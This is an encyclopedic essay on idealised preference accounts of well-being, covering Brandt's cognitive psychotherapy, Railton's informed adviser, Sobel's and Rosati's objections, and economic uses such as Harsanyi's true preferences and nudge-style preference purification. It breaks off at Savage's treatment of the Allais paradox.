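# Idealised Preferences in Collective Deliberation, the Long Reflection and Self-Enhancement

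## What idealised preference accounts say

An idealised preference account holds that what is good for someone depends on what they would want under better conditions than their actual ones, which might include fuller information, more consistency or more time to reflect. Philosophers have mostly used such accounts to explain well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Welfare economists use them to judge policies, and people who write about humanity's distant future have asked what the whole species would want if it took long enough to think. All these accounts start from actual preferences, which are what a person or group wants now. They also need an idealising procedure, the real or imagined steps that turn actual preferences into corrected ones.

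The usual example comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams found it "just very odd" to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. It is more natural to say that he thinks he has a reason but doesn't, even though drinking it would make sense given what he believes.

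Hardly anyone disputes this, but the case proves less than it seems to, because someone who thinks that actual wants settle everything can accept the verdict too. The man wants a gin and tonic for its own sake, and he still wants one after somebody tells him about the petrol. He was wrong only about the means. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses the philosopher Donald Hubin, who holds roughly that only the things people actually want for their own sake count, and that disappointment on getting something is a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake.

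Suppose the same man instead prefers gin to whisky, whisky to beer, and beer to gin. He would pay a penny to swap beer for whisky, another to swap whisky for gin, and a third to swap gin for the beer he began with. His preferences are inconsistent, and information alone won't fix that, because no fact about the drinks determines which preference he should give up. Without the preference for beer over gin, gin ranks first. Whisky ranks first if he
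 gives up preferring gin to whisky, and beer does if he gives up preferring whisky to beer.

Or suppose that he knows it is gin, his preferences are consistent, and he wants to sit at this bar drinking for the rest of his life. If he is mistaken in this case, the mistake is in his final aim. Correcting it would require value change, which is a change in what someone cares about for its own sake rather than in their beliefs about means. Most of the philosophical problems with idealised preferences come from corrections of this kind, but the petrol case, which persuades many people to accept the idea, doesn't involve one.

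### The general scheme

Take a person A and an idealising procedure I. Then:

> x is better than y for A if and only if, and because, A as changed by I would prefer x to y.

The options x and y can be anything A might care about, such as drinks, careers, laws or whole futures. The words "for A" make the value relative to A, so the same career can be better for one person and worse for another. A can also be a group, and then I must include a way to get from many people's preferences to a single one.

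Nearly all the content of a particular theory is in I. David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, starts from the formula that values are exactly the things we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. The formula leaves open what the attitude of valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily or just happens to hold. Choosing the conditions is itself a hard problem, and some choices are much more demanding than others. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes informed preferences, which people are able to form from accurate information and considered judgement, from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends the informed kind and calls the ideal kind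 extreme and untenable, partly because of the many objections to full information.

A claim about what A "would prefer" can be true even if nobody runs the procedure, and this makes some philosophers uneasy. Sobel imagines a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. He thinks the lack of desire does not show that eating some would do the person no good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* argues that a benefit the person does not actually desire has no place in a desire theory, and that anyone who counts it has a list of objective goods and is using hypothetical desires to find out what is on the list.

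The most important words are "and because". Two friends might agree that A should take whichever job a well-informed A would prefer, but disagree about why that job is good for A. One thinks it is good because the informed A prefers it. The other thinks it is good because it brings friendship and achievement, which well-informed people tend to notice. The first friend makes constitutive use of the procedure, treating its output as what makes the job good. The second makes evidential use of it, treating the output as a sign that the job was good anyway. They will agree about which job is good for A as long as the procedure gives sensible results. If the informed A prefers something dreadful, the second friend can conclude that the sign was misleading, but the first can reject the result only by choosing a different I.

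Fumagalli describes the same divide in economics. Some economists equate welfare with preference satisfaction. Others treat preferences as reliable indicators of welfare, provided that people seek their own benefit and are good judges of it.

The philosopher David Enoch turned the distinction into an objection in 2005, and Sobel retells it. People who want to know the time have good reason to charge their watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right and charging the battery would be pointless. Enoch argues that constitutive theorists are in this second position, because they idealise preferences even though, on their own view, there is nothing for preferences to be accurate about. He suspects them of adjusting the theory until it gives answers they already believed on other grounds.

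Sobel replies with an analogy to testing which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester will have the taster rinse between samples and will vary the order. The favourite depends only on what the taster likes, but these precautions aren't arbitrary, because they give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour. Similarly, a desire that depends on ignorance is a desire for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be". This seems a good defence of idealising A's information and imagination. It gives much less support to a procedure that makes A cleverer, or has A argue with strangers or reflect for a thousand years, except where those things help A see what the options are like. Sobel grants that an idealisation loses this rationale if it can't guarantee an accurate forecast.

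### What the corrected self wants, and for whom

The scheme is ambiguous because A as changed by I might prefer x either for that changed A or for the actual A.

*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) works through Michael Smith's example of a woman who loses a game of squash so badly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with the racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual woman walks over, she will hit her opponent. On the exemplar model, A should do what the corrected A would do, so the woman has reason to go and shake hands. On the adviser model, A should do what the corrected A would want the actual A to do, so she has reason to leave the court and calm down, which is the sensible answer. The exemplar model also has a more general problem, called the conditional fallacy. A fully informed person has no wish to look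 anything up, so the model implies that an ignorant person has no reason to learn.

Peter Railton's theory included an adviser from the start. In *Moral Realism*, a 1986 essay that opens his *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), he imagines a person, A, becoming A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows all the facts about A's body, mind, history and surroundings. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's place. In his example, A is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and although he also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, he would want Lonnie to drink them.

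Railton, however, holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would want them. Lonnie-Plus would want them because they are good for Lonnie. Read strictly, this fails the "because" clause above and puts the best-known adviser theory closer to the evidential use than to the constitutive one. The classification isn't clear-cut, though, because these facts include Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so his good still depends a great deal on what he is like.

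Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, objects that a theory tying reasons to advice loses the link to motivation that made such theories attractive, since people can be unmoved by the advice of a better self. Tubert responds by counting more facts about A as part of A's circumstances. Her adviser must take as given A's capabilities and any desire of A's that doesn't rest on another desire. The adviser therefore takes account of a sudden craving for pickles, but disregards a wish to catch the Number 5 bus if A wants to catch it only to reach the beach and the bus doesn't go there.

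If the man at the bar's wish to drink his life away rests on no other desire, Tubert's adviser can weigh it against the other things he wants but can't discard it. Railton's adviser, who is asked what A should *want*, has more freedom and could recommend a change of values. So whether idealising can change final aims depends partly on the choice of adviser.

### The conditions

Six kinds of condition come up again and again. Each has a setting where it carries most of the weight.

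| Condition | What it changes in A | Where it does most work |
|---|---|---|
| Information | false or missing beliefs | public policy for consumers, patients and savers |
| Vivid imagination | A's grasp of what an option would be like | one person choosing between ways of life |
| Consistency | preferences that clash or run in a circle | economics, where analysts need a stable ranking |
| Argument with others | opinions that A has never had to defend | group deliberation |
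| Time | conclusions that A reached too early | the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps |
| Altered abilities | intelligence, memory, the capacity to feel | self-enhancement |

Information and imagination play different roles in idealising preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest possible age. He may now leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. Reading him a job description would give him facts but probably wouldn't change his preference. Smith, in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, points out that Williams gives knowledge and imagination separate roles. Williams thought that a more concrete sense of what something involves can remove a desire for it or create a new one. Lewis's account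 requires only imagination, while Railton's requires full information as well.

### Where the idea came from

Sobel traces idealised preference accounts to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, which says that the better of two things for a person is the one they prefer when fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick gave the idea its modern form in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He wrote that if we define "good" by desire at all, we should mean what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it.

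Roderick Firth moved the idea from well-being to ethics in 1952. He analysed moral judgements as claims about how an ideal observer, who is impartial and knows all the non-moral facts, would react. This observer is therefore not an improved version of any particular person. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), returned to the individual and identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts. On Richard Brandt's 1979 account, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

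Railton introduced the idea of an idealised adviser in 1986. In 1989, Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Smith extended the approach to moral rightness in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997), Copp summarises Smith's analysis as the claim that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and then argues that the two are different.

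### The attraction, and the rivals

People adopt the view because they want to allow that we can be wrong about what is good without believing in values that exist independently of anyone's mind, and it is hard to do both. Smith gives a sharper version of this problem in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, yet someone who sincerely makes one seems bound to have some motive to act on it. Motives require desires, but beliefs and desires are separate things, and it is hard to see how having one could guarantee the other. Smith's solution is to treat a moral judgement as a belief about desire, roughly that one would want to do the thing under suitable conditions. A woman who believes she would want to keep her promise if she were thinking clearly, but has no desire to keep it, is irrational by her own standard.

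In its constitutive use, the idealised account is a form of subjectivism, the view that a person's attitudes ground what is good for that person and don't merely track it. Subjectivism in this sense still allows that people can easily be wrong about what is good for them. Lewis insists that his theory does not make whatever we think about value true. He is more troubled by the idea that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed. He says his theory doesn't quite imply this, but comes "too close for comfort".

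A rival subjectivist view, the actual-preference view, holds that what people want now determines what is good for them, with no correction. Economists like it because choices reveal preferences and can be measured. The standard counterexample is a teenager, forbidden to go to a nightclub, who holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother. Defenders can reasonably reply that pulling the trigger would frustrate many weightier preferences he also has. The monk is a harder case for them because he wants nothing outside the monastery, so he has no such preferences for them to appeal to.

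The other rival is value realism, the view that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them or would want them after any idealising procedure. Philosophers use the label differently. Railton calls himself a realist, although he thinks human value exists only because humans do. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, uses the term more strictly and counts any account that makes reasons depend on desires as anti-realist, including one whose defender calls it realist. A realist in this stricter sense can still consult idealised preferences, but only as evidence of what is good.

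Realists have an argument about the order of explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Aristotle. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to have done, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy a desire of theirs. If wanting works this way, the scheme has the order of explanation backwards.

The two sides disagree about a case from Rawls. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options and free of neurosis, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. A constitutive theorist has to say that this is the best life for her, and some are willing to. Those who reject that conclusion may add conditions to I until she no longer wants to count grass, which is the patching Enoch complained about, or they may accept the realist view that this is a poor way to spend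 a life whatever she would want.

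## What full information would do to a person's preferences

Rawls simply stipulates that the grass-counting mathematician is fully informed. With cognitive psychotherapy, Brandt tries to explain how a person would absorb the information and how it would affect their desires. Merely knowing a fact often doesn't change a desire. For example, a smoker can know about lung cancer for forty years and still enjoy every cigarette.

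### Brandt's test

In Brandt's procedure, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, in an "ideally vivid" way and at suitable moments. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt rules out the influence of prestigious people, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods such as relaxation. He borrowed from research on real therapies but kept only the parts that work through facts and logic, because anything else could introduce somebody's values. If a person wants something for its own sake, that desire is irrational if it would not survive the procedure, and otherwise rational. Brandt then proposes that philosophers replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

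It isn't obvious why facts should affect a desire that doesn't depend on a belief about means. Brandt's answer, which Piper summarises in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, comes from the psychology of conditioning. People come to like many things because those things once accompanied something pleasant. The liking can fade if the thing starts to accompany something unpleasant, if the pleasant thing no longer accompanies it, or if people keep reminding themselves how it differs from similar things. Brandt relies mostly on this last process.

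Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes an infant who gets condensed milk and loving care at the same time, and grows into an adult who craves condensed milk so much that she neglects her friends. Under Brandt's test, whenever the craving came on, she would picture the milk giving her sweetness and a full stomach but not affection or company. If the craving faded, it was irrational, because it depended on a link between milk and care that holds only in her history. If it stayed as strong as ever, Brandt would have to call it rational.

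Brandt lists four sources of desires that he expects would not survive full information. Some desires rest on false beliefs, like the ambition to become a stockbroker to please parents who would rather have a happy child. Others come from advertising or culture instead of experience, or from an atypical example, as when one dog bite leaves someone afraid of all dogs. The rest come from severe early deprivation, as when a poor childhood produces a drive to pile up money. Piper doubts that this drive would fade, and she seems right to, since someone who thinks hard about how poor they once were may feel proud of their money and want more of it.

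Brandt also noticed that his test might class far too many desires as irrational. A liking for Christmas carols is a conditioned response, and so is affection for one's mother, and either might weaken a little in someone who kept dwelling on how it began. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that such repeated reflection *would actually* weaken it. Piper replies that "would actually" is just as hypothetical as "conceivably could", so Brandt has not distinguished the two. I don't think this objection works as stated, since "this glass would break if dropped" is also hypothetical but has a definite answer.

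Her practical point is better. Brandt's defence of morality requires him to claim in advance that benevolence is rational, but he can't do that if only a trial can show which desires would shrink.

Some desires that seem like they should obviously fail the test also pass it. Sennett's examples are a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends and goes on drinking. If no amount of vivid information changes the craving, it passes. Brandt accepted this, granting that some desires learned firmly enough in childhood would survive any exposure to the facts and so qualify as rational. Sennett calls that a serious mistake and suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that facts don't change. The alcoholic's craving would fall into this category, but so would many harmless likings, and the test would then be no help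 in evaluating most of what people want for its own sake.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raised a problem about the representing itself. It runs roughly like this:

1. Cognitive psychotherapy works by representing facts to a person.
2. There are several ways to represent any one fact.
3. Different ways of representing it can leave the person with different desires.
4. Facts and logic don't single out one way as correct.
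5. So facts and logic don't settle what the person would want after the procedure.

The smoker could learn about the risks from a percentage, a widow's story or a film of a cancer ward, and each could lead to different preferences. Brandt's demand for vividness favours the film, but a film about the pleasure of an evening cigarette could be equally vivid. Showing the smoker everything doesn't help much, because somebody still has to decide how often to show each film and which to show last. The problem doesn't arise in the petrol case, where every sensible representation leads to the same preference. It matters most for someone who makes constitutive use of the procedure, because there would be no fact about what is good for the smoker when different representations lead to different preferences.

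### Railton's adviser

Brandt asks which desires a person has left after treatment, while Railton asks what an improved version of the person would advise. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, starts from the simple view that whatever people desire is good for them and repairs it in steps. Besides knowing the facts about an option, the person may need to know the alternatives, be clever enough to understand this information, have experienced the options, and reason properly from means to ends. These changes make the informed self a very different person. A labourer's informed self who has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems might wish to spend the day on a hard proof, but that wish is poor evidence of what would be a good day for the labourer. Shemmer's last repair is therefore to treat the informed self as an adviser, as Railton does.

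Railton thinks ordinary life contains a crude version of this process. In his story, dehydrated Lonnie has no adviser, drinks the milk and feels worse. He then sees a sign for 7-Up, which he knows from home, and buys a bottle. He drinks several more that day and wakes up much better. On later trips he reaches for something similar, and eventually he wants clear drinks when he is ill and dislikes the idea of milk. He may never find out why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism, by which people tend to keep the wants that turn out well. It matters to his theory because he wants a person's good to help explain what happens to them. For example, another traveller, Tad, has the same illness but wants clear fluids from the start, and perks up while Lonnie mopes. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better, whatever either of them believed.

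Railton admits that the mechanism is unreliable, and that people can live a normal life without ever noticing some of their most fundamental interests. It should work best where options are easy to try and the results come quickly. He extends it to a student who expects to be a mathematician, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy. That seems plausible for a choice of courses, but nobody can try several whole lives and then return to the one that suited them.

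Shemmer's own worry is what guides the adviser. Railton gives the adviser information and skill at pursuing goals, but the goals are the adviser's own, and his wanting something for the actual person doesn't show that it is good for that person. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, for example, but this is no sign that cleaning is good for the neighbour. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which the theory was meant to define. Railton has a partial answer. His adviser has to imagine being in the actual person's place, so an adviser who recommended drudgery would be recommending it for himself.

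But the informed self would still advise according to his new values. Suppose he has converted to a religion, and the facts permit the conversion without requiring it. He would want his unconverted self to convert too. Shemmer deals with this by requiring the adviser to recommend only what the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, at least on the word of someone they have reason to trust. This stops the convert from recommending conversion. Shemmer acknowledges that, as a result, what the adviser can reasonably recommend no longer matches what most people think of as well-being.

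### Whether one mind can compare the lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach is unworkable. This is the same Sobel who later defended idealising with the ice-cream test, and the two positions are compatible. One can think that an accurate impression of the options is the right thing to ask for and also doubt that anyone could have accurate impressions of all of them at once. His argument has this shape:

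1. To define what is best for a person, the informed self must correctly judge every life open to that person.
2. Some lives cannot be judged by someone who hasn't lived them.
3. Living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias.
4. So no single informed self can judge them all.

The orphan raised as a monk illustrates the third premise. Having no conception of any other life is part of what his life is like. Someone who has spent thirty years as a cook can move into the monastery and keep the same hours, but they will know what they are missing, so they won't be living the monk's life.

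Sobel considers two ways for the informed self to get the experience. In the serial model, it lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, so each life affects how it experiences the next. Putting the monk's life first works only if no other life depends on innocence. In the amnesia model, the informed self forgets each life before starting another and gets all the memories back at the end. In an essay co-written for the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous crazy88 sets out two of Sobel's objections to this model. Suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, especially for someone whose outlook now includes a thousand other lives. The process might also drive the informed self mad, and adding sanity to the ideal conditions doesn't help if anyone similar enough to the actual person would go mad.

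Sobel has two more objections that don't depend on amnesia. The first is that the informed self's outlook changes over time, so there are many informed selves, who may disagree, and picking the one from a particular time would be arbitrary. The second is that an informed self who has known near-perfection might see the actual person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. That judgement would come from the contrast with near-perfection, and the actual life might be perfectly pleasant.

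These objections are not equally good. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern dismisses the objections about madness and contempt because an ideal judge need not have these human weaknesses. That seems fair if the judge can be any mind, but it is less convincing if the judge has to be a version of a particular person, who does have human weaknesses.

Don Loeb made a similar argument in a 1995 paper that Gwern summarises. A person would need lifetimes to learn enough, and their verdict on what is good for them could keep changing as they learned more. If they stopped at the science of their own day, what is good for them would depend, implausibly, on when they happened to live. A much more powerful mind could get through the material, and Gwern sees no obstacle to imagining one, since physics allows many kinds of psychology besides the human one. But each power added to that mind makes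 it less like the person whose good it is judging.

### Whether the adviser still speaks for the person

Connie Rosati's 1995 paper on full information starts, as Norlin (1995) reports in a review, from the idea that people's good must connect with what they care about. Shemmer describes the argument that she builds on it:

1. If something is good for a woman, then learning that she would want it under the ideal conditions should have some pull on her.
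2. She might learn that her informed self wants it for her and feel no pull, because she denies that this person is really her.
3. So the informed self's wanting it is not enough to make it good for her.

Subjectivists can't easily dismiss this, because it appeals to their own reason for being subjectivists. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own.

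Rosati is not certain of the argument. She allows that the informed self needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as it addresses the concerns that made the woman want a better-informed view. Her other worry, which is harder to answer, is that taking in so much information would change a personality in so many ways that nobody could rule out its acquiring repugnant traits. Full knowledge includes vivid knowledge of every cruelty and humiliation, and someone who had absorbed all that might become kinder or callous.

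Rosati also complains that these theories identify people with their current motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include personal ideals. A timid man who wishes he were brave would then pass that wish on to his informed self. This answers the complaint about ideals, but it can't guarantee that he would still want to be brave once fully informed.

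A recent objection to Railton runs into the same question. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, although it has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. Listening to music is good for David for its own sake, so informed David would want him to go. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell that informed David would want this, and argues that Railton has three possible answers, all of them bad:

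- **Nobody else can tell.** What is good for David then rests on personal desires that the theory leaves unexplained, and the account becomes circular.
- **We can tell from what David is like now.** He is already a music fan. But then his good depends on his present state of mind, and the theory loses the objectivity that Railton wanted. It also leaves out people who have never heard music and would love it.
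- **We can tell from what David would be like with full information.** He would become a fan. But the actual David may feel nothing when he hears music, so it is hard to see why he has any reason to go.

The first two answers are less damaging to Railton's theory than Zhuang claims. Facts about David may settle what informed David would want even if observers can't discover it, and Railton's theory requires only those facts. Railton also promised only that a person's good would be independent of what anyone *thinks* it is, not that it would be independent of their mind, and people can be wrong about their own tastes. The third answer is more serious, because it leaves David with advice from somebody who enjoys things that he doesn't.

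The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an extreme version of this. He points out that a being with full information would be nothing like a well-read human, and imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, in which immensely complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something the actual Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, tries comparing it to abstract jazz, and admits that the closest short answer to whether any of it is conscious is no. The actual Joe could create either this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the point of the puppies, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

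By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the same process. But he would agree whether the process had shown him something precious or had simply turned him into an alien. Carlsmith adds that one could also build a dog or an ant up into the same sort of godlike mind. Few people would consult such a mind about whether to put the dog down, and it isn't clear why the human case should be different.

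### Three replies

One reply is to give the adviser less information. Gwern quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy's suggestion that a theory with a more modest information condition might avoid Sobel's and Rosati's objections, and Sobel's later defence of idealising similarly requires only an accurate impression of the option under consideration. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration and Lonnie's stomach, which would fit on a page. Reading that page would not turn someone into an alien, so the reply answers the objections based on galaxy Joe and Loeb's lifetimes of study, and it greatly weakens Rosati's worry about changed personalities. It doesn't answer Velleman's objection, because even a single fact can be represented in several ways. It also fails to answer Sobel's objection when the choice is between whole lives. Someone deciding whether to stay a monk or become a cook needs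 to know what it is like to be each, and Sobel thinks one mind can't hold that information. It is also hard to limit the adviser to relevant facts. If a fact is relevant whenever learning it would change what the person wants, only someone who has already considered all the facts can pick out the relevant ones.

Railton's own device is to ask what the informed self would want for the actual person. This works well for the labourer and the mathematics, and it makes the third answer in David's case much less troubling. If David feels nothing when he hears music, informed David knows it, and would either leave him alone or suggest a slow way of acquiring the taste. But an adviser can still look down on the person he advises and recommend death, and he must still have compared the lives. The device doesn't help with galaxy Joe either, because galaxy Joe is already advising the actual Joe, who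 doesn't know whether to trust the advice.

The remaining reply is to accept that some lives have no ranking. torekp, a commenter on Gwern's outline, compares well-being to baldness. A good account of well-being can leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of "bald" shouldn't classify every head as bald or not bald. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life is better. This answers the objection that informed selves disagree, and it means Velleman's conclusion limits the theory's precision rather than refuting it. But the theory becomes less useful the more often the versions disagree. If they agree about drinks and split over careers, marriages and religions, it gives no ranking on the choices where people most want one. Agreement also would not prove that the informed versions speak for the actual person,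 since every version of galaxy Joe might favour the mirrors.

crazy88 prefers to let the versions settle their differences. The essay is about how an AI could work out what people value, and it considers simulating many versions of a person, developed from different starting times along different paths, and having some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No member has to live more than one life, so both amnesia objections disappear, and the votes give a way to combine the many voices. The contempt for ordinary lives may remain. Each member also knows only its own life from the inside, and so may misjudge how good it is compared with the others. crazy88 thinks that this might be fatal to a definition of what is good for someone but tolerable in a method for finding out.

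Gwern similarly drops the requirement that the informed self never make a mistake, on the grounds that any moral system will err somewhere. This is easy to accept for people who use the procedure evidentially, but harder for those who use it constitutively, because they have no independent fact for the informed self to be mistaken about. Railton can accept it because he grounds a person's good in facts about the person. torekp suggests studying those facts directly. If we could explain why informed people tend to want fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, we might not need to imagine the informed people.

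## Corrected preferences in economics and public policy

Governments have to act on some view of what people want. They can't wait for people to try every life open to them, so their economic advisers use simpler corrections. They look for signs that a choice came from ignorance, haste or the layout of a form, and then estimate what the person would have chosen without that influence.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

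In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those the person's behaviour shows, even when they rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi takes true preferences to constitute a person's good, because he holds that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants.

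In a later essay, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that doesn't work on the type he has. As in the petrol case, nobody will object if the doctor prescribes something else. Drug addiction is harder, because an addict may already know every relevant fact. Harsanyi goes by the addict's considered judgement. If the addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he means it by seeking medical help, his informed preference is to stop, however often he gives in. If he decides the opposite after equally careful thought, his informed preference is to keep using it.

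Harsanyi asks what an addict would conclude on reflection, whereas Brandt asks which cravings would survive exposure to the relevant facts. Harsanyi therefore needs a way to tell a considered judgement from a passing one, and an addict's resolution to quit, made on a bad morning, can look like either.

Harsanyi wanted true preferences for a theory of morality. To compare two societies impartially, he says, imagine having an equal chance of being any of the *n* people in each. A rational chooser would pick the society with the higher average utility:

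> W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Each U measures how well one person's true preferences are satisfied. Suppose a hundred people would each gain 1 unit from watching a man's public humiliation, and he would lose 60. The total would rise by 40. The spectators may not be wrong about anything, in which case correcting their preferences wouldn't change the total. Harsanyi therefore excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true preferences. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else.

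This exclusion differs from idealising. It implies that society should ignore what the spectators want, not that they are mistaken about it, and the reason comes from a moral view that they may not share. The exclusion is also hard to apply. A cleaner might resent her employer's bonus out of spite, or because she thinks it unfair, or both. Harsanyi thought that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, but he didn't offer one.

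### Laundering

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, looks for grounds for such exclusions in people's own preferences. The usual protection against a cruel majority is a system of rights, which Goodin describes as an output filter. An output filter counts every preference and then blocks certain results, while an input filter excludes certain preferences from the start.

The choice of filter matters in practice. Suppose most people in a town dislike a religious minority. A right to worship stops the council from closing the minority's temple, but the dislike can still influence which streets the council repairs. An input filter would keep the dislike out of that decision too. The right may also block too much, for example if the council wants to close the temple because its roof is unsafe.

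Goodin launders preferences by asking why people want what they want and what else they want. His main example is smoking. If someone repeatedly tries and fails to quit, he takes the attempts as better evidence of their deeper preference than the continued smoking. This inference is plausible for smoking but unsafe as a general rule. A gay man from a strict church may try for years to stop being attracted to men. By the same reasoning, his attempts would reveal a deeper preference for being straight, but it is at least as likely that the church's teaching distorted his wants.

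Goodin also thinks officials can judge some of people's interests better than the people themselves, particularly where small probabilities or the distant future are involved. Each smoker can believe that somebody else will get cancer, but an official planning for millions knows that some of them will. Goodin relies on elections to keep officials honest, which is a weak point because the voters are the same people who supposedly misjudge their long-term interests. He replies that voters judge officials in a more general way and over a longer period.

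### A pension default, step by step

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine the policy programme that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein built on corrected preferences. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) recommends changing how options are presented, while leaving people free to choose, to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Working out what the person would have chosen under those conditions is called preference purification.

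Take Ruth, an invented employee who can join her firm's pension scheme by filling in a form.

1. **Observed choice.** Ruth never fills in the form. At another firm, which enrols everybody unless they object, people much like her stay in.
2. **Suspected error.** A form shouldn't affect how much money someone wants in old age, so inertia is probably at work.
3. **Inferred corrected preference.** With full attention and self-control, Ruth would join.
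4. **Policy.** Her firm enrols new staff by default and lets them leave.

The weak step is from 2 to 3. The comparison suggests that people follow the default, but it doesn't show which default leads them to the right choice. Infante and colleagues make the same point with Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's coffee mug experiment. Students who owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show that either price in particular is mistaken.

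The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have suggested discarding choices that people made while their attention or reasoning was impaired, and respecting whatever the remaining choices agree on. If Ruth never opened the envelope with the form in it, her failure to join is no evidence of what she wants, and the same is true of the staff who stayed in at the other firm if they never opened theirs. The planner then has to look at other evidence, perhaps what people choose when an employer makes them tick yes or no, or what Ruth says about her savings.

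Ruth may also have read everything and still prefer to send the money to her mother. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that people can prefer something without believing it is better for them. For example, someone can want a party to win the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect her interests. So even if we knew exactly what Ruth would choose if she made no errors, we might not know what would make *her* better off, yet Thaler and Sunstein's standard equates the two.

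The fact that Ruth stays in after her firm enrols her is also weak evidence of what she prefers, because if inertia explains why she hadn't joined before, it can also explain why she doesn't leave.

### Letting people revise their own choices

A more direct method is to show people an inconsistency and ask what they want to do about it. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself in 1954, with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He then rewrote them as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

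| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Within each pair of gambles, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage picks. If he ignores those tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Savage decided that he had made an error and reversed one of his preferences, although he still felt drawn to his original ones. Under his theory, the original two preferences were inconsistent with each other, but the theory didn't determine which one he should give up.

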